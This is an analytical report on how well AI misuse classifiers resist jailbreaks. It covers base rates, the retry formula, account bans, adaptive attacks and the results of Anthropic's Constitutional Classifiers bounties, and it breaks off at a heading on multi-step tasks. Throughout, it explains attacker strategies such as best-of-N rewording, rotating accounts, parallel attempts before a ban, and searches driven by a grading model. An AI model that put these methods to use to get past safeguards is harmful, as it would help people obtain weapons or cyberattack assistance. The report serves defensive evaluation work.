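All of these calculations need a base rate, and published estimates are poor. Axelsson's paper acknowledges that its rate was an assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, puts malicious requests at roughly 8% of all queries to deployed chatbots, the figure in the table's last row. At that rate, a detector that is right about 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless queries has a precision of 44%. But one of the paper's two sources for the 8% is ToxicChat, a dataset for studying toxic language in chatbot conversations. A base rate for insults is of no use in judging a classifier for requests for help with nerve agents.

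The share of live traffic that a classifier blocks equals πd + (1 − π)f, the true alarms plus the false ones. When misuse is rare, the first term is tiny, so developers commonly use the refusal rate on production traffic as a stand-in for the false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. For rare misuse, the refusal rate is in effect an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because the classifier can't have blocked more harmless exchanges than it blocked in total.

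The same calculation limits how high the base rate can be. If 8% of exchanges had contained the kind of harm that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues was trained to detect, its flag rate of 0.05% would mean that it caught at most 0.6% of them, which is hard to reconcile with how well it resisted red-teaming. The true base rate for weapons-related misuse must be far below 8%, but we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether it is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Precision is just as uncertain, but a developer can estimate it directly by having experts label a random sample of the blocked exchanges.

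Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic, because the false-positive rate does. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public collection of chatbot conversations. If misuse is rare and its base rate and detection rate stay the same, precision would fall by about the same factor. Abbasi and colleagues found that, at a 2% attack rate, their first detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

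A low count of detected misuse is not evidence that misuse is rare. The count is the number of harmful exchanges multiplied by the detection rate, so ten confirmed cases a day could mean ten harmful exchanges with nearly all detected, or a thousand with 1% detected. A detection rate measured in a test may not apply, because the people who get through may be using methods the test didn't include. Reading a random sample of exchanges the classifier let through would help, but only a little. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found nothing harmful, up to 0.03% of the exchanges let through could still be harmful, which is 30,000 a day in the illustration.

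Attackers can also change the base rate by sending more or fewer harmful requests. Cárdenas and colleagues assumed that an attacker could vary both the frequency of attacks and the detector's error rates within set limits, then picked the threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. On intrusion data from 1998, that threshold had a cost of 0.027 per program run over a different three weeks from the evaluation period, compared with 0.069 for the threshold that had looked best during evaluation.

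### What rarity does not change

The base rate determines how much a reviewer should trust an alarm and, together with the miss rate, how many harmful requests get through in total. It doesn't affect a particular attacker's chance of getting through. Someone who sends one harmful request succeeds with probability q, however many other people are trying the same thing. In the illustration, q is 1%. If the base rate fell from one in a million to one in a billion, precision would be about 0.0002% and nearly every alarm would waste a reviewer's time, but q would still be 1%.

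The rarity of misuse can indirectly help attackers. If reviewers find almost nothing but false alarms, the company has a reason to raise the threshold, which would increase q for the few people who intend harm.

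## What does a false-negative rate become when an attacker can retry?

A classifier with a 1% false-negative rate gives a single harmful request a 1% chance of getting through. But a user whose request is blocked can usually send another, and the chance that at least one gets through rises with every attempt.

### The retry formula

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance q of getting through, and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The classifier blocks a single attempt with probability 1 − q, so it blocks all k attempts with probability (1 − q)^k. The attacker fails only in that case, which makes the chance of at least one success

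1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Attempts (k) | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 69 | 99.9% | 50% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

When the miss rate q is small, an attacker needs about 0.7/q attempts for an even chance of getting a request past the classifier and 3/q for a 95% chance. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the attempts needed by ten, from about 69 to 690 for an even chance. That may deter someone typing by hand, but a program can send 690 requests almost as easily as 69.

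The 3/q figure comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule for tests with no misses. Even if a classifier catches all n items in a test, the result can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate high enough that an attacker with n attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. Requests do differ in difficulty, which can make the formula badly wrong.

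### One miss rate, three classifiers

Suppose 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request always get past a classifier and the rest never do. A tester who tries many wordings once each measures a miss rate of about 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it a thousand times still has only a 1% chance of success, because the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, as the formula predicts.

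Real systems usually fall in between. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and a classifier that scores the answer may block one and miss the next. The table compares three invented classifiers with the same 1% miss rate. With the "even" classifier, every wording has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. With the "patchy" one, a tenth of wordings have a 10% chance and the rest have none. The "fixed" classifier always lets the same 1% of wordings through and blocks the rest.

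| Attacker's method (illustration) | Even | Patchy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One wording, 10 times | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| One wording, 100 times | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 random wordings, once each | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Blind repetition always succeeds less often on average when wordings differ in their chance of success than it would if they all had the average chance, because many of the repeats go to wordings with little or no chance. If a wording succeeds with probability q on each try, its chance of failing k times is (1 − q)^k. This is a convex function of q, so its average over unequal wordings is higher than its value at the average q.

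That average applies to an attacker who picks a wording blindly and keeps using it. An attacker who switches wordings after a few failures will eventually find a weak one, and can then reuse it or share it. A wording that has worked once will work on a tenth of later attempts against the patchy classifier, and on every later attempt against the fixed one. Concentrating misses in certain wordings therefore protects against repetition but makes each weak wording more useful to the attacker who finds it.

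A classifier's misses can also depend on the topic of the request. If it always misses questions about one topic and always catches the rest, an attacker who needs an answer on a different topic gains nothing by rewording.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that trying 500 random variations of each request got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 56% of requests, about 22 times as many as repeating the original wording 500 times. With 10,000 variations, the figure rose to 89%. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured both kinds of retry together on small open models. The first few repeats of a variation helped about as much as new variations, but further repeats helped less and less.

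All of these attackers choose at random. An attacker who learns from each block can do better, and q then rises from one attempt to the next.

### What happens when testers keep sampling

Researchers who test attacks on open models often judge only one answer per prompt, produced by taking the most probable next word at every step. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five automated attacks on four open models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful prompts. They drew many random answers to each attack prompt and counted a success if an automated judge rated any of them harmful.

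One attack succeeded on 32% of the prompts against Llama 3.1 8B when the testers drew one answer per prompt, and on 65% when they drew 50. Against a version of Llama 3 with an added defence, the same attack's success rate rose from 3% to 12%. Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%), so a buyer who compared them on single attempts would have picked the one weaker against a persistent attacker.

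These models had no separate misuse classifier, so the results measure how often their trained refusals failed. The retry formula still applies, with q as the chance that a refusal fails. But resending the same request may help an attacker less against a classifier that scores only the request, because the same text gets the same score each time.

Beyer and colleagues also sent the prompts without any attack, up to 1,000 times each. The table shows the results for two models at the highest randomness setting in that comparison, alongside what the formula predicts if every prompt has the average single-attempt chance.

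| Attempts per prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, measured | Formula, q = 12% | Defended Llama 3 8B, measured | Formula, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 31% | 72% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 56% | over 99.9% | 3% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 71% | over 99.9% | 13% | over 99.9% |

The formula that uses the same q for every prompt is far too pessimistic here. After 1,000 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had not given a harmful answer to 29% of the prompts, though it had given one to some others on the first try. The single-attempt figure is too optimistic, since the success rate rose with retries by almost sixfold against Llama 3.1 8B and by more against the defended model. The figures in the defended model's column are rough, because there were only 100 prompts and its 1% is based on about one of them.

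### When the judge makes the mistake

Part of any such rise may come from errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly rates 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the retry formula applies to those errors too, and 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

The measured success rate of repeated attempts can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain harmful requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% when the judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. In Biroli's experiments, a blind human check of 500 answers from one model found that only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another.

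To correct for this, Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 answers that their judge had rated harmful. They reported that 59% of the single answers were truly harmful, compared with 54% when the answer was the only one flagged in a run of many. They then multiplied the single-answer success rates by the judge's precision, and for repeated samples they estimated the chance that at least one flagged answer was truly harmful. The attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 25% with one answer, but only from 65% to 62% with 50, because most of the successful prompts had produced several flagged answers.

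The exact size of this correction is doubtful. The corrected single-answer figures imply a precision of about 79%, but the text gives 59%, which would have cut 32% to 19%. Several flagged answers are also weaker evidence than they seem if the judge consistently misjudges a certain kind of answer. But the discrepancy in precision is too small to explain the gap between one sample and 50.

### Forecasting success at large numbers of attempts

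Testing every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict the results from smaller samples. The obvious method is to measure each prompt's own success rate, apply the retry formula to it, and average over the prompts. This avoids the mistake of assuming the same q for every prompt, but a prompt that yields no harmful answer in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero. The formula then predicts that it will never yield one, even if more attempts would.

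Feng, Liu and colleagues measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They ran three attacks against two models on 159 harmful requests and used the first 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The obvious method underestimated that rate by 12.04 percentage points on average. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 77% when the true rate was 93%.

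Their own method assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can include many rates just above zero. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have very low success rates. For illustration, if α is 0.4 and half the requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, about 20% will still not have succeeded after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This method cut the average error to 1.66 points.

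*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average success rate rises so slowly. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase, but at any number of attempts there are harder prompts for which that chance has barely fallen. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, that testers learn more by concentrating their attempts on prompts that have not yet succeeded, since a prompt that fails a quarter of the time and one that fails three-quarters of the time will both succeed within a few attempts.

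Biroli disputes that α stays fixed. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on two small models, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster and faster, so assuming a constant α overstated the models' robustness. Biroli's forecasts of that share were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured value, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues. Most of these attacks needed access to a model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

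Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the developer's point of view. A test on a thousand requests may find no failures, but the product will receive millions. If request i has its own chance pᵢ of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which becomes the retry formula when all the chances are equal. Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest chances. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate pᵢ for each request in a small sample, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate how high the top value will be in a larger set. An observer doesn't need to see a failure for this, because the model's own word probabilities give the chance of a particular harmful answer even when it is tiny.

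The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. This is useful for spotting a danger that a small test would miss, but a tenfold error could mean that an attacker needs 690 attempts for an even chance of success rather than 69. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more direct way to estimate a single request's chance of success, which could improve such forecasts.

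### The race between success and a ban

In the calculations so far, a blocked attempt costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each block ends the account with probability b. An attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The request gets through, with probability q.
- The classifier blocks it and the developer bans the account, with probability (1 − q)b.
- The classifier blocks it and the account survives, with probability (1 − q)(1 − b).

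If the account survives, the attacker is back at the start. Sooner or later the attempts end in a success or a ban, and the chance that success comes first is

q / (q + (1 − q)b).

If the classifier misses 1% of attempts (q) and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban (b), an attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. Without bans, the same attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. But even with bans, an attacker who can open 20 accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.092)^20, or about 85%, of succeeding at least once.

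| Miss rate q (illustration) | Ban chance b | Success with one account | Success with 20 accounts | Accounts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 85% | 8 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 18% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 18% | 70 |

When q is much smaller than b, the chance per account is close to q/b, so making a ban ten times as likely protects about as well as cutting the miss rate to a tenth, as the last two rows show.

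The price of an account matters just as much. With q = 1% and b = 10%, an attacker uses about 11 accounts per success on average. Using invented prices, each success costs about $22 if a new account costs $2, and about $5,500 if each account requires a fresh identity that costs $500. Identity checks can make an attack far more expensive even when the developer can't improve the classifier, and a very good classifier offers much less protection if accounts are free and unlimited.

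A high b also hurts innocent users. In the earlier example, a person sends ten harmless exchanges a day to a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If every block carries a 10% chance of a ban, that person has a 17% chance of losing the account within a year. If the developer instead bans an account on its tenth block, the innocent user's risk falls to about 1 in 46,000, while the attacker's chance of success per account hardly changes, at 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Counting blocks is therefore much better than banning at random, provided that false positives are spread evenly across users. A virologist with a false-positive rate of 1% would reach ten blocks in about 100 days at the same level of use.

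An attacker's chance of success also depends on how quickly a ban takes effect. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can automate many attempts in parallel. If 100 attempts at a 1% miss rate went out before the first ban took effect, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%, whatever the value of b. Human review before a ban protects innocent users, but it can leave time for these attempts unless the developer suspends the account during the review.

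Researchers developed this way of measuring a defence while studying image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) assumed that the service cancels an account as soon as it detects an attack, and scored their defence by the number of accounts an attacker would need. *Blacklight* (2020) assumes an attacker who already controls many accounts and continues the attack from another after each ban.

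The number of blocks can also matter more than the number of attempts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that a flagged query harms an attacker more than an unflagged one, since it can lead to throttling or suspension. Its attacks triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, in some cases by making many more queries in total. Reporting only total attempts would make those attacks look worse than the ones they replaced, although they would use up fewer accounts.

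For language models, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring separately how much bans delay an attacker. Testers who attack the classifier keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent, which reflects both the miss rate and the time needed to get a new account. Because the developer in the paper is hypothetical, it gives no measured values.

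Developers ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These totals don't give a value for b, because they cover every kind of violation and b depends on how many blocked attempts come before a ban. They also don't show how many banned users came back with new accounts.

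Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated violations of the usage policy among the reasons a user may lose an account even after proving their identity. Such a ban is harder to escape than one on an account that needs only an email address. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports, however, that the policy on these checks doesn't apply to business customers, including programmers who reach the model through its API. Those customers may face other checks, but an attacker can choose the kind of account that is easiest to replace, so that account determines how hard it is to retry after a ban.

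## What happens to the miss rate when attackers adapt?

The retry formula uses the same miss rate, q, for every attempt, which suits an attacker who picks wordings at random. But most people who are blocked try to work out why, and if they guess well, their next attempt is more likely to get through than the last. A test on a fixed list of attacks measures roughly the starting value of q. How far q then rises depends on the attacker's budget, skill and access to the system.

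### What an attacker learns from a block

An attacker who sees a block learns that the wording scored above the threshold. Suppose that q starts at 0.1% and that the attacker learns enough from each block to raise it by another 0.1 percentage points (invented figures). The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding within 37 attempts, compared with about 690 if q stayed at 0.1%. Even the 37th attempt has less than a 4% chance of working, so a tester who looked only at single attempts would see nothing alarming.

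An attacker learns faster when it can tell which failures are more promising. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, built an automated attacker in which one language model writes candidate attacks and another grades each result from 1 to 10. They added the grades because the method would have been random search if it had only a success-or-failure signal. Attackers can grade their own failures, so hiding the classifier's score helps less than it might seem.

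In another experiment, they trained an attacking model against Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether planted text has changed what a model does. The attacker's early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. It also helps an attacker to know how a defence works. Against a defence called MELON, with Llama-3.3-70B as the guarded model, the automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with it.

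A developer could give attackers less information by making blocks harder to notice. But a student whose harmless question triggered the classifier needs to know what happened, and a notice that explains this gives an attacker the same information.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of the defences. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request they tried. For MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in material an AI agent reads), the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

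Four of the twelve defences were separate filters, like misuse classifiers. The table shows the results for each filter guarding an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive search could send up to 800 queries per scenario and see the filter's score.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
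|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard. PIGuard also resisted adaptive attacks better than the other filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Few products could run at that operating point, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would remain resistant if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

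The fixed figure comes from one template and the adaptive figure from up to 800 queries, so some of the rise between the two attack columns comes from plain retrying and the rest from learning. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. The medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort that the harder scenarios need.

These filters look for planted instructions, which can read like ordinary office text. The dangerous content that a misuse classifier looks for is probably harder to disguise while keeping it useful, so the 71% and 94% are weak evidence of how often a good misuse classifier would fail. But a low rate on a fixed test probably can't be trusted for misuse classifiers either. With GPT-5 Mini as the guarded model, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a filter, but the adaptive search succeeded in 49% to 81% of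 cases.

The same team ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of these defences for $20,000 in prizes. Few individual submissions worked. For example, only 1% succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Guard in front of it. But at least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

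That comparison favours the humans because it compares one run of the search with the best of up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two. Much of the human advantage seems to come from having many people with different ideas, and a developer whose product has millions of users faces the same variety.

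### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of people attacking a misuse classifier. Sharma and colleagues reported two main tests in 2025, each on a different system.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, in a bug bounty. About 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gives. None of the 113 reports showed all ten questions answered with even half of an unguarded model's detail, though nine showed more than six answered.

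The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The team calibrated usage logs against the hours participants reported and estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The bounty also shows that an average success rate can be far below that of the best attack. Of a random tenth of the participants' prompts, 0.5% succeeded against a system with both classifiers. Most of the prompts were poor attacks, since even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them. Success also varied widely by question. Only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty did for the easiest.

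One report at first seemed to describe an attack that got answers to all ten questions. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this as a correct detection, even though the user read the harmful text.

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues built new classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and raised far fewer false alarms. They generated thousands of jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the training data. These attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

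Anthropic ran the two tests on different systems. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack by red-teamers. The chemical-weapons version refused only 0.38% more conversations, but it faced only generated attacks. Anthropic also built a version of the improved classifiers for the full range of weapons, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. It resisted the bounty's prompts better than the prototype had, but people had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so the comparison may not be representative, as the paper notes.

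In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. It covered only chemical weapons, according to VentureBeat, and had eight questions, or levels. The Decoder reported that somebody had passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, but that no single jailbreak had yet worked on all eight. By the end, 339 participants had sent more than 300,000 messages, and four teams had shared $55,000 in rewards, one of them for a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

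The bounty and the public challenge took a similar number of hours but ended differently. The systems, questions and participants all differed, so the comparison can't show why. Still, the bounty result did not guarantee that the demonstration version would resist attack, and attackers got past it within days.

### The 2026 successor

In the original design, one classifier saw only the request and another saw only the answer. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier, and could also get harmful answers that looked harmless without the request.

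An attacker who gets past the classifier with these attacks gets help from a less competent model. The team found that two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% respectively. But the two attacks differed considerably in how much they reduced accuracy, so a determined attacker can probably find one that reduces it less.

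The exchange classifier that replaced this design takes more compute to run, so the team put a small classifier in front of it that passed on only about 10% of traffic to it. In the final version, the linear probe does this first check and also contributes to the final score. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if it got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

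| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

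The number of jailbreaks per thousand queries counts distinct successful strategies, each of which an attacker could reuse. It isn't a miss rate, because it doesn't measure how many individual requests got through.

The probe improves the final score because it makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On recorded red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. An attack that gets a low score from one is therefore less likely to get a low score from the other. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone and less often against the combination. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

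Since those exchanges were a fixed test, the team then had people attack the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop.

The final system's rate is based on one high-risk jailbreak, which is weak evidence. If the system were no stronger than the separate classifiers in the first row, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three systems that read the whole exchange had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries combined, less than half the rate in the first row. There is therefore better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps than that the final system is the strongest of the three, although the rewards and some of the questions also changed between campaigns.

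Anthropic summarizes the improvement in false alarms as a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a rise in refusals of about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of individual exchanges refused over a month, and a conversation can contain many exchanges. Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that version, the new design reduced refusals by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The fall in computation is much clearer, from 100 to 3.5.

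Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, meaning one that got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail. The 30-hour jailbreak must have got six or seven answered. The paper's general definition requires only a majority of the questions, so by that definition the red-teamers may well have found a universal jailbreak. The headline result therefore depends on the stricter criterion. One reason to use that criterion is that a novice may need help with every step of making a weapon.

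### Success against effort

In the bounty on the two-stage cascade, participants made 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that got every question answered. According to a footnote in the same paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both results are correct, and they are two points on a curve that plots an attacker's chance of success against effort. For a given system and kind of attacker, that curve can only rise. "No universal jailbreak in N hours" gives the curve's height only at N hours.

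The height at N is also uncertain. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, finding none in 1,736 hours can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one per 580 hours. At that rate, ten people each working a 40-hour week would together have an even chance of finding one. The true rate could be far lower.

A constant rate is also a generous assumption because it counts a beginner's hour the same as the hundredth hour of someone who has learned how the classifier behaves. Active participants in the prototype's bounty averaged about 26 hours each, while the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to discover. If an attack needs 100 hours of one person's accumulated experience, 183 people could spend thousands of hours between them without anyone reaching that point. More people bring more ideas, so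 a large crowd isn't simply worse than one persistent expert, but the total hours don't distinguish between the two.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also compared two models released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes of expert time, while the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

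Each of those times is a single observation, and luck can change discovery times a great deal. If they followed an exponential distribution (the pattern that a constant rate of discovery produces), the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The factor of 40 is therefore very rough, but the improvement is probably real, especially because the 10-minute attack was already public and the 7-hour one had to be new.

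The times also depend on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore describes a system that OpenAI has since changed, and nobody outside the company knows how the update changed the curve.

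Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, though that result, too, applies only to one level of effort.

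Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power and asking only whether the defence breaks. In their view, a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. By that standard, the institute's 10-minute and 7-hour systems both failed, and the difference between them doesn't matter. This is the right standard for a defence that has to stop a government, but it discards useful information about a misuse classifier. Many would-be attackers have little money or patience, and every extra hour gives the developer more chances to notice and ban them.

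Effort figures go out of date because a better attack method moves the whole curve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that manual red-teaming took before such tools existed may be a poor guide to the effort an attacker would need with them.

### Red-teamers and real attackers

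A developer could object, with some justification, that all of these tests overstate the danger, because red-teamers have more skill and better access than the people who would actually misuse a model. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to participants and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. In the later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues also gave red-teamers free access and sample questions with the marking criteria. Nasr and colleagues' automated search had access to the filters' scores, which a commercial service would normally hide. The UK institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the 7-hour one.

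Better access explains only part of attackers' success. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues had limited feedback and didn't know which defences they faced, if any, yet collectively they succeeded in all 29 scenarios.

Red-teamers also have weaker incentives than some real attackers. The prototype's bounty paid out as soon as an answer reached half of an unguarded model's detail, so participants had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. The same payment rule could also inflate the results. Many of the best reports relied on harmless-sounding rewordings or on very long answers that scored points under the marking scheme, and Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied.

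Automation makes skill less important, at least for attackers who can get the tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's team asked a system a dangerous chemistry question, which it at first refused to answer. A program then sent thousands of prompts until the system answered in detail. Running that program again takes far less expertise than writing it.

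The main problem with the reply is that only the first person to find a universal jailbreak needs the skill. The institute's experts needed just 10 minutes to jailbreak the weaker of their two biology systems because someone else had already published a method. Expert hours understate the protection against a novice working alone but greatly overstate it against one who copies a working jailbreak. The protection added by the later hours of expert effort therefore depends on whether the finder shares the jailbreak and how soon the developer notices and blocks it.

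## What if a harmful task is spread over many requests?

Most seriously harmful projects take more than one answer. Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs help at several stages, and a misuse classifier has a chance to block each request. How much this helps the defender depends on whether the individual requests look harmful. In a chained task, every step is recognisably harmful, so the attacker has to get each one past the classifier. In a divided task, each request is harmless on its own, and only the combination is dangerous.

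### Chained tasks

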